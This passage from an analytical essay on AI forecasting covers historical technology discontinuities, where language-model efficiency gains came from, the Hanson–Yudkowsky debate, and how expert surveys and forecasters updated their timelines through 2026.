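- At two units a year, 200 units is 100 years of progress.
- Only five years have passed, so the jump is 100 − 5 = 95 years.

AI Impacts called a jump "large" if it was worth at least a century of progress, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new figure plainly fell outside it. Ten events produced jumps that were both, including the first great Egyptian pyramid, the first two telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the first nuclear weapons. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one such jump. These jumps occurred on average about once per trend per thousand years, but they accounted for about 14% of the progress in an average trend.

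These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. Suppose only 20 of every 1,000 trends contain a large, clear jump. Someone who asks around for striking examples will hear about many of those 20 and few of the other 980, and could easily end up with 12 in a sample of 38, a rate of 32% when the true rate is 2%. AI Impacts therefore treats its results as an upper bound, but only a rough one, because the researchers had data on some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it.

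The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researcher extends. AI Impacts compared the steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, with the Royal Navy's largest ships. Measured against an exponential curve, which grows by a constant percentage a year, the Great Eastern was about 400 years early. But the Navy's ships had been growing faster than that, along a curve that heads towards infinite size at a finite date, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

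The choice of measure matters at least as much. Nuclear weapons brought about 7,000 years' worth of progress at the earlier rate in the energy released per unit weight of explosive, but it is unclear whether they made explosive power cheaper. Across the whole study, the 16 measures of a single product feature, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, while the six measures of how well a product did its main job averaged 0.3. AGI is defined by how well a system does a very wide range of jobs, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to it, although it comes from only six trends.

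### AlexNet and chess

Two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither contains a jump of more than ten years. One of them includes AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep learning boom when it won the ImageNet image-labelling contest in 2012. The contest had begun only in 2010, when the best entry mislabelled 28.2% of the images, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. The best entry of 2011 mislabelled 25.8%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives AlexNet's error rate as 16.4%, while every other team that year was at 25% or more.

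The best error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and AlexNet lowered it by another 9.4 the next year. At the earlier rate, that drop would have taken about four years, so AlexNet put progress about three years ahead of the trend.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because even a program that made no mistakes would have failed the test. At 2.4 points a year, a jump of more than ten years would have required the error rate to fall by over 26 points, and it had only 25.8 points left to fall. AI Impacts also tried a logarithmic scale, on which each halving of the error rate counts equally. On that scale, AlexNet was about four years ahead of the trend, and a program would have needed an error rate below 10% to count as a ten-year jump.

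The earlier trend also comes from only two contests, which give a single year-to-year change. If the best team of 2011 had done slightly worse and mislabelled 27.5% of images, the same arithmetic would make AlexNet a jump of about 15 years. A baseline this short can't show whether AlexNet was an ordinary step or a break from the trend.

AlexNet changed the field because other teams could copy its method and kept getting better results as they built larger networks. By 2015 the winning error rate in the image contest was 3.6%, lower than the 5.1% of a trained human annotator. It had fallen by about 40% a year since AlexNet, compared with 9% between 2010 and 2011. Researchers also found that similar networks worked on speech and text, which image contest scores could not measure.

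The chess data are much better because they cover 34 years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings of the best program from 1984 to 2018. Over that period, programs went from losing to good amateurs to beating any human, and the most noticeable departure from the trend was a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress at the usual rate. But the association rated programs that it could run on ordinary computers, so its list leaves out Deep Blue and AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess in 2017. Laboratories may therefore have made bigger leaps that these ratings don't show.

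### Faster progress without a jump

A new method may produce a one-off gain, after which progress returns to its old rate (a level jump), or it may make progress faster from then on (a rate change). AI Impacts found several rate changes, and the size of the initial jump was a poor predictor of them.

| Record | New development | Jump | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest superconducting temperature | The ceramic YBCO, 1987 | 140 years | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year |
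| Land speed | Jet-propelled cars, 1960s | None over 10 years | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |
| Aircraft speed | The Fairey Delta 2 jet, 1956 | 19 years | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
| Books produced in western Europe | The printing press, 1400s | Unclear from sparse data | Doubling in 104 years | Doubling in 43 years |

YBCO, the ceramic that superconducts at 93 kelvin, brought both a jump and a faster rate. The first jet car set no remarkable record, but land speed records then began to rise about 90 times faster. (If each stretch of the record counts as a separate trend, two later jet cars made jumps of 12 and 13 years.) An engineer could have predicted the faster rise without any data on jet cars. A piston engine drives a car through its wheels, so tyre grip limits how hard it can push. A jet engine pushes against the air instead, and its power was already known from aircraft.

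Jumps and rate changes tend to occur together. The rate of progress changed fairly sharply at some point in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one of the changes coincided with a jump. This quick count hasn't been carefully checked, but it suggests that a forecaster who sees a jump should also raise their estimate of the chance of faster progress afterwards. Progress can also speed up without much of a jump, as it did with jet cars. The faster growth in AI's time horizon since reasoning models appeared may be another example.

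### Where the efficiency of language models came from

Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can measure how much computing power a new method saves. A method that matches the old one's performance with a tenth of the computing power has a gain of 10×. Multiplying the gain by the computing power used gives effective compute, the amount the old method would have needed.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, training data and date. By their estimate, the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. They extrapolated this to a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. Over the same years, developers increased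 the computing power they used about a million-fold.

The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, accounted for 7.2× of this efficiency gain, although the data were consistent with anything from 3.3× to 46×. If the compute needed halves every eight months, the field's most celebrated new method would have been a one-time jump worth a little under two years of progress. Ho and colleagues also checked whether efficiency improved faster after the start of 2016, 2017, 2018, 2019 or 2020. Only the 2017 date made a pronounced difference, and they did not think this was strong evidence of a lasting speed-up.

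Their main formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computing power in a small model as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption by training small models. They removed improvements one at a time and measured how much more computing power the model needed. Most single improvements saved less than 2×. Because the improvements overlapped, a model with all of them was only 7.9× more efficient than one with none, compared with the 21.7× given by multiplying the separate gains.

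They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that process text one word at a time, at several sizes. At an easy performance target the transformer was about 8× more efficient, and at a harder one, which took more computing power, it was 29×. When they extended these curves to the largest models of the time, the gain was about 77× at the scale of 2017 and 352× at the scale of 2023. (The 2023 figure is for an early type of transformer and the others are for a modern one, so the real growth was larger.)

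The two studies divide the total very differently. Because gains multiply, the shares in the table are shares of its logarithm, so a 10× gain counts as half of a 100× gain.

| | Ho and colleagues | Gundlach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain by 2023 | about 22,000× | about 3,360× |
| Switch to the transformer | 7.2× (20%) | 352× (72%) |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 2× to 4× | 3.7× (16%) |
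| Other changes | no separate estimates | 2.6× (12%) |

The second change in the table came in 2022, when DeepMind researchers showed that developers had been making their models too large for the data they trained on. The benefit of this change grows with scale, as the transformer's does. The other changes include "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each word. Gundlach and colleagues estimate its gain at 2×, based on other people's research.

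If they are right, a single breakthrough can look like years of steady improvement. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, gives an example. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times greater at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. If everyone switched to transformers in 2018 and then only built bigger models, the method would not have improved after the switch. Yet a study that compared each year's models with LSTMs would find efficiency rising by about 39% a year. Gundlach and colleagues get a similar result from their own figures. The efficiency of recent designs grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not when measured against an ordinary transformer.

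A new method's value is therefore hard to judge when it first appears. Tests on small models would have shown the transformer's advantage to be about 8×, which is useful but not extraordinary. Its full value emerged only when developers spent far more on training. The next method of this kind may also look modest at first, so a forecaster should ask for tests at several scales and check whether the advantage grows. A smooth trend in efficiency is also weak evidence that researchers are finding new ideas at a steady rate. The trend could slow if spending on computing power did.

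The 352× figure is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which discusses an earlier version of the research, points out that the curves extrapolate from tiny experiments by a factor of about 100,000. The gap would also shrink if LSTMs could be tuned better, and few people have tried to tune them at large scale. But the transformer's share seems unlikely to fall all the way back to 20%, because its advantage was already growing within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

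A larger gap in both studies is training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model design and one public text collection from each of several successive years between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models using different combinations of the two. Better data gave a 12× gain, and better designs gave 3.7×. Every design was a transformer, so the experiment measured progress within one method, and that progress came mostly from filtering web pages more carefully. The gains may not carry over to the largest models, which can learn from messier text. The test questions were also fairly easy and mostly multiple-choice.

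Computing power probably contributed more than any of these changes, however the credit is divided. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that improvements shared across the industry made training 7.5× more efficient, while the computing power behind the leading models grew nearly 5,000×. All these studies concern initial training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that reasoning models were worth roughly another 10× on some science and mathematics tests, which would make them one of the larger single steps.

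### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the size of advances

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, began arguing about the size of advances. Yudkowsky thought one AI project might find a few powerful ideas and quickly overtake everyone else. Hanson thought this was very unlikely, because most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements spread across many organisations. The disagreement also affects timelines. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away and doubted that progress was "lumpy" enough for it to arrive without much warning.

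In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without using any human games. After three days it was better than any person. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as evidence against Hanson's view that AI needs a great stock of specialised knowledge from many sources. If that view were right, throwing away centuries of human Go strategy should have made the program worse, but it became stronger and simpler. In about two years, computers had also gone from never coming close to beating a professional to far surpassing all of them, and no program had to improve its own code to do it.

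Hanson replied in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* that one big earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of how often big earthquakes happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. In an earlier post, *How Different AGI Software*, Hanson had argued that a Go program, like an ordinary software product, has a narrow range of abilities. A single innovation sometimes makes a big difference to such a product, though most of the value usually comes from many small improvements. One innovation matters much less to a national economy, because so many separate activities contribute to it. Hanson expects AGI to be more like the economy because it must do nearly everything.

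The earthquake comparison rightly treats a second large event as strong evidence, but it gives too little weight to the first. Suppose that leaps as big as AlphaGo Zero happen in AI either once a decade or once every 50 years, on average. The chance of seeing at least one in five years is 39% at the higher rate and about 10% at the lower, a likelihood ratio of about 4. The chance of seeing at least two is 9% or 0.5%, a ratio of about 19. Someone who shared Hanson's confidence and gave the once-a-decade view only a 5% chance should have moved to about 17% after AlphaGo Zero. The true ratio was probably lower, because Yudkowsky could choose the most striking result from a field that works on many problems at once. But modern deep learning was only five years old in 2017, while seismologists have long records of earthquakes, so each large event in AI was a bigger share of the available evidence.

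Hanson did propose a test based on citations. If machine learning advances in unusually big steps, a few of its papers should collect an unusually large share of citations. But the pattern of citations is nearly the same in most fields, once each paper's count is divided by the field's average. Hanson admitted that the test could miss a real difference between fields, because the pattern would be the same everywhere if citations depended on a paper's rank within its field instead of the size of its advance. A reader of the post raised a different problem, that small contributions can add up to a sudden result. Many of the improvements that led to the atomic bomb added nothing to its explosive power until they were combined, when it went from zero to about 20,000 tons of TNT.

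The research on language models suggests that each of them was partly right. If one change supplied 72% of the logarithmic gain in efficiency, then advances have been much more unequal than Hanson expected. But the transformer didn't put any single team far ahead, because Google published it, every developer could use it, and its advantage grew over years as they all spent more. Progress since then seems to fit Hanson's account better, since so much of it came from cleaning up data. Secrecy could still let one team pull ahead. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* also finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much computing power as others to reach the same ability, although private methods matter most for small, cheap models and much less for the leading ones.

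## Did forecasters move too little on deep learning?

AlphaGo Zero's predecessor, AlphaGo, had already surprised many people. In January 2016 DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European Go champion, by five games to nil. Journalists reported that experts had expected such a result to take another ten years. If so, the experts had badly underestimated deep learning. Enough other forecasts of AI progress made between 2012 and 2023 have come due to check whether forecasters in general moved too little.

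### AlphaGo, with the hardware counted

In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage (2016) asked how much of AlphaGo's strength came from better methods. AlphaGo combined neural networks, which suggested moves and judged positions, with a search technique that earlier Go programs already used. When DeepMind tested it on 48 ordinary processors and one graphics chip, it was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, two of the best earlier programs. The largest version it tested ran on 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips, far more than anyone had previously reported using for Go.

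Extra hardware alone raised AlphaGo's Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength, from about 2,200 to well over 3,000. A player who leads by 800 points should win about 99% of games. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two working on its own Go program. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was impressive but slightly less of a leap than it looked.

The expert prediction that superhuman Go was ten years away also had less support than the press suggested. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had made a similar prediction, but nobody had polled the field. Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, one year too early.

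Hardware explains much of AlphaGo's jump in skill, but that was no reason to expect slow progress afterwards. OpenAI later calculated that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about tenfold a year between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. A method that turns computing power into skill will keep improving as long as developers keep buying more, so forecasters who discounted AlphaGo because of its hardware should also have considered how much more computing power later systems would use.

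Brundage published this analysis the day before AlphaGo began its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, and wrote that the evidence for a larger revision would be stronger if AlphaGo won, if a program could learn from self-play alone, or if the same approach worked in other games. AlphaGo won 4–1, and DeepMind achieved the other two results within two years. Brundage's remaining reservation was that researchers had found general methods for building narrow programs, which is a different achievement from building a general program.

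### What AI researchers expected

The best record of researchers' wider expectations comes from three surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe and colleagues, 2017) reported the 2016 survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reported those of 2022 and 2023. Each time, her team surveyed people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply.

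| Survey | Responses | Response rate | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

Each respondent gave three year-probability pairs. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The dates in the table are the years when the average curve reaches 50%.

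In Grace's surveys, the forecast date for machines being able to do every task moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, although Google published the transformer and OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in that period. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey from 2019 with an easier target, which was for machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. That survey also produced a date of 2060. Then, in the 14 months to October 2023, the date in Grace's surveys moved 13 years earlier.

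The 13-year shift in the median, from 2060 to 2047, is a smaller update than it sounds, because modest evidence can move the median a long way when a distribution is spread over many decades. In 2022 the combined answers gave 10% by 2029 and 50% by 2060, which implies about 33% by 2047 on a straight line between those points. In 2023 they gave 50% by 2047. The odds rose from about 1 to 2 to even, which is the change that Bayes' rule gives for evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.

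The wording of the question affected the forecasts more than anything that happened in AI during those years. In 2023 the dates by which respondents expected machines to be able to do every task and every occupation were 69 years apart, although machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, since occupations are made of tasks. Between 2016 and 2022 the date for tasks moved earlier while the date for occupations moved 28 years later. Half the respondents were asked for the year by which they would give a certain probability, and half for the probability they would give for a certain year. In 2023 the 50% date for every task was 17 years away in one group and 34 in the other.

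With effects this large, the dates themselves are unreliable. Changes in the answers to one fixed question are more informative, and the 2023 change was statistically clear among respondents asked to name years. Grace and colleagues also tried to limit bias in who replied by paying participants and revealing little about the topic beforehand, and they found that most groups responded at similar rates. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but researchers who had published in the original two gave much the same answers as everyone else.

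Surveys from the start of the deep learning boom can't extend the series back. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, wanted to update a survey from 2012 and 2013, partly because recent successes might have brought the predicted dates closer. But only 29 of that survey's 170 respondents were leading AI experts, and 72 had attended a conference on AGI, so any difference from later results could come from the change of sample. For more recent data, Grace told AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon.

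The researchers who left the date at about 2060 did not necessarily update too little. Anyone who had expected advances like the transformer had no reason to change their forecast when those advances came. The researchers surveyed in 2016 also gave earlier dates than later respondents did for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare.

The 13-year jump in 2023 is more suspicious, because part of it was probably a late reaction to what researchers could have known in 2022. GPT-3 had been available for two years when the 2022 survey closed, and ChatGPT, launched that November, was a similar model that anyone could try. But GPT-4, released in March 2023, was new evidence. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so many may have been considering the question seriously for the first time.

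One of their 2023 forecasts has already failed badly. They expected AI to prove publishable theorems, or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, about 20 years after it could write a bestselling novel, which would be in the 2040s at the earliest. By August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs (Ajeya Cotra, *Hurtling through 2026*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

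### Steinhardt's contest

Forecasts of AI test scores can already be checked, unlike forecasts of human-level AI. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of competition problems that require a worked answer, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams in dozens of subjects, from high school to professional level.

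The best score on MATH was then 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022 and 52% for June 2025, and Steinhardt was startled by their optimism. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%, so AI had made nearly four years of expected progress in one. That score came from Minerva, a large language model from Google that had extra training on mathematical text and wrote out its reasoning step by step. Minerva combined known techniques at large scale, so the forecasters' error need not have come from failing to foresee a new idea.

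The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU. They overestimated progress on one benchmark, which measured how well image classifiers withstand deliberate attempts to fool them. Hypermind's software limited how widely a forecaster could spread a prediction, which may have caused some of the misses. One participant, commenting on *AI forecasting one year in*, gave a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have included the MMLU result, but was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above the 95th percentile.

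For the second year of forecasts, Steinhardt spent an hour with his research group in July 2022 listing possible sources of improvement, and published new predictions in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. A year later, in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he found that the MATH result had landed at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. Both are close to the middle, where a good forecaster's results should often fall, although two results are a small sample.

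Hypermind's forecasters had the same information and did well on MATH the second time. But their median for MMLU was 72.5%, below the 74.2% that Steinhardt had estimated would come from simply combining two published advances. The true score was far outside their predicted range. This is one of the clearer cases of under-updating, because the group had made the same mistake on the same test a year earlier.

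### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tested a larger group in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or catastrophic risk in general. They answered questions about threats to humanity, argued in teams, and earned rewards for accuracy and persuasive reasoning. By mid-2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

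| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected clean hydrogen to cost much less by 2024 than it did, and machines to be removing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they were. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other a continuation of the current trend. Those rules benefited from the many questions about rare events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably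 more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

Some superforecasters had clearly missed recent news. In the tournament's opening stage, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, although Minerva had just reached 50%. They later raised the forecast, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress, but the new forecast was still too low.

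Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes the same people's forecasts of more distant events. The median superforecaster expected "advanced AI" by 2060 and the median expert by 2046. To qualify, a single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult video game. On a question that is still open, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed, while the AI experts gave 9%.

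Their answers varied with the wording, as the researchers' had in Grace's surveys. In a questionnaire after the tournament, superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070, when its definition required cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or an equally profound change. They also gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100, which can't both be right for one forecaster. (These are medians, so the inconsistency may not belong to any one person.)

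The most accurate participants did not agree about the long-term dangers, so they had no shared view to which others could give more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The superforecasters' poor results on AI benchmarks are therefore weak grounds for dismissing their views on extinction.

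### Cotra's itemised revision

Forecasters rarely explain which evidence moved them and by how much, but Cotra did in 2022. In 2020 she had published a model, based on estimates of the brain's computing power, of when AI would have an effect as large as the Industrial Revolution's. At the time, she gave this a 15% chance by 2036, with a median of 2050. In 2022 she raised the chance by 2036 to 35% and moved the median to 2040. She calculated that the change in the 2036 figure implied a likelihood ratio of 3.05, since the odds had risen from 0.15 ÷ 0.85 to 0.35 ÷ 0.65.

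Her reasons for an earlier date were, roughly in order of importance:

- She lowered the bar. AI that could automate most AI research would soon lead to AI that could automate other sciences, so it would be enough.
- Such a system would not need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, which removed a reason to expect very expensive training.
- She gave more weight to the possibility that a language model would be enough if developers made it about as large as a brain.
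- Investment in AI research would probably grow as AI became profitable, and AI might speed up the research itself.
- Deep learning had kept improving with scale and had not hit a wall.
- Some benchmarks, including Steinhardt's, had risen faster than forecasters expected.
- Her 2020 figure for how much computing power a dollar could buy had been too low by a factor of nearly ten.

Most of this factor of three came from rethinking the problem rather than from new results. Only the fifth and sixth reasons are mainly about events after 2020, and she ranked them near the bottom. The fifth could not have moved her far, because she had already given an 80% chance that the methods of 2020 would be enough with more computing power. If two years of success had made her certain of this, her probability for each date would have risen by at most a quarter, from 15% to about 19% for 2036.

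She also had reasons to expect a later date. Companies had been slower than she expected to turn language models into useful products. DeepMind's discovery that developers had been training models on too little data also implied, in her model, that a brain-sized system would need more data than she had assumed. Some readers objected that a cheaper way to train a model can't delay AI, because developers could still use the old way. Their objection seems right, unless one assumes that AI must be the size of a brain and be trained with the most efficient ratio of data to model size.

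Cotra suspected biases in both directions. A large change would make her earlier forecast look unreasonable, which tempted her to move too little. But most of her friends already expected AI soon, and she heard much more criticism that her timelines were too long than that they were too short.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander thinks the 2020 report was right about the power of scale but that its date in the 2050s is no longer plausible. Cotra's short-term record since then is mixed. She reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that for 2025 she had overestimated results on nearly every benchmark on her list and underestimated AI companies' revenue. She had predicted an annual rate of $17 billion for December 2025, and the actual figure was $30.5 billion, although her starting figure may have been too low.

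In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A month later METR estimated a new model's time horizon at about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she called her forecast much too conservative. She may have abandoned that forecast too quickly, because METR had few tasks that long and the 95% confidence interval for its estimate ran from about 5 to 66 hours. In August she reviewed ten predictions about particular tasks and judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

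### Is the charge of under-updating fair?

The tournament's four AI results count less against the forecasters than four independent results would, because all four came from improvements in language models. If the results were independent, their joint probability would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 on the experts'. If they all depended on the same thing, their joint probability could be as high as that of the least likely result, which is 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The true joint probability is probably nearer these percentages. Even so, the results were almost four times as probable on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'.

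Steinhardt's contest adds less evidence than it seems to, since it used two of the same benchmarks. Open Philanthropy examined a broader set of questions from a Metaculus forecasting tournament and found no evidence that the community had overestimated or underestimated AI progress. More recent results conflict. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks. But in Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert on a separate panel expected a score of 33% on a hard programming test at the end of 2030, and a model reached 33% on one set of its problems soon after the survey closed. The evidence supports the claim that forecasters underestimated language models on academic tests between 2021 and 2025, but not that they generally underestimate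 AI.

A forecaster can also defend a low probability by saying that unlikely things happen. This defense is strongest for the olympiad forecasts, which look the least accurate. In October 2022 the best model could solve about half of the MATH problems, which are much easier than olympiad problems, and the public would not see a reasoning model for almost two years. To think success likely, a forecaster had to expect a large further advance in less than three years. The 2.3% forecast was probably too low, but a forecast below 10% was defensible.

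The defence is much weaker for the superforecasters' opening forecast on MATH. They gave only a 5% chance that the record would rise by more than about five points in two years, when it had just risen by 43 in one step. Public evidence supported a higher forecast, and Steinhardt's group made good use of it in an hour. The superforecasters updated too little, regardless of what happened afterwards.

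The remaining defence is that benchmarks measure skills that are easy to test, and AI may acquire those long before it can do most jobs. Cotra's review supports this. In July 2026 several AI systems got a perfect score at the mathematics olympiad, but she found no sign that an AI could organise a wedding for 100 guests, which takes months of dealing with caterers, photographers and relatives. This does not excuse the forecasters who were wrong about MATH, since the question they answered was about the benchmark itself, but it does limit how much their mistake should change anyone's view of their timelines.

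Revenue grew faster in 2025 than either Cotra or the combined forecast expected. This is some evidence on the other side, since customers pay for work rather than test scores. But AI systems could earn a lot of money from a few very useful skills without being general. Cotra did not think that reaching her milestones early should automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme ones, such as the full automation of AI research. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

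## How have forecasts moved since reasoning models appeared in 2024?

Several people, including Cotra, have published a forecast and revised it more than once since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Their revisions are easier to interpret than changes in a survey's median, which can move simply because different people answered. Most of these forecasters expected AGI sooner at first, moved their estimates later during 2025, and have moved them earlier again since early 2026, although measured progress was much steadier.

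### The measured pace

Two measures cover the whole period. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from about 40 tests into one score, and METR's time horizon is the length of software task that a model completes half the time. In the July 2026 podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin says the index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 until September 2024, and two to three times faster after that. Time horizons doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and about every four months afterwards. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at 3.6 months in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. At that rate, the time horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold before mid-2024.

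Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested whether the change was real by fitting several curves to past results and checking how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Three of four measures, including these two, had clearly sped up, and reasoning models seemed to be the cause. Two separate straight lines fitted those three best, which suggests that the rate changed at a particular time.

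Some observers expected the faster pace to be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, argued that it would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. METR's November figure shows no sign of a slowdown so far.

### Closer, then later

In April 2026 one forecaster charted how predictions had changed among people who had published at least two dates for roughly the same milestone. The milestone was AI that does most purely mental work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Most of them moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025 Kokotajlo, his colleague Eli Lifland, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the Metaculus community all moved their dates later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised their date between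 January and April 2026 moved it earlier, including the forecaster who made the chart.

The chart is rough because its maker accepted fairly different definitions of AGI, guessed some of the uncertainty ranges, and rounded every forecast to one of four dates. The first two dates are "2023 or earlier" and "early 2025", so the chart can't separate the effect of reasoning models from that of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Kokotajlo also doesn't fit the first part of the pattern. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that between the summer of 2024 and April 2025, his median for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028.

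In late 2025, people were more pessimistic about AI progress than the measurements suggested they should be. Wiblin recalls that reasoning models seemed less general than people had hoped and that most users found AI agents too unreliable for real work. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, was on the existing trend, but the public considered it a flop. Anyone who had expected the trend to continue had little reason to change their forecast, but some forecasters had given considerable weight to faster progress.

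### Greenblatt and the missing jump

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029, and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. He thought extra spending on reinforcement learning might produce a leap in AI's ability to write software. No leap had come by August, and in his review of GPT-5 he cut the two figures to 15% and 45%.

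The first change implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.53. He did not publish the judgements behind it, but made-up numbers show how the absence of a leap can change a forecast this much. Suppose a leap in 2025 had a 60% chance if full automation would arrive by 2029, and a 25% chance if it wouldn't. The chance of no leap was then 40% in the first case and 75% in the second. The ratio of these is 0.53, which lowers a 25% forecast to 15%. A leap would have raised it to 44%. Anyone who would shorten a timeline after a breakthrough has to lengthen it, at least a little, if the breakthrough doesn't happen.

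Greenblatt also estimated what automating AI research by 2029 would require. He thought AI would probably need an 80% success rate on month-long tasks by the start of 2028. To reach that, time horizons would have to double every 96 days, but he expected them to double about every 170 days. Even once AI reached that success rate, he thought it would probably take well over a year to automate all research engineering.

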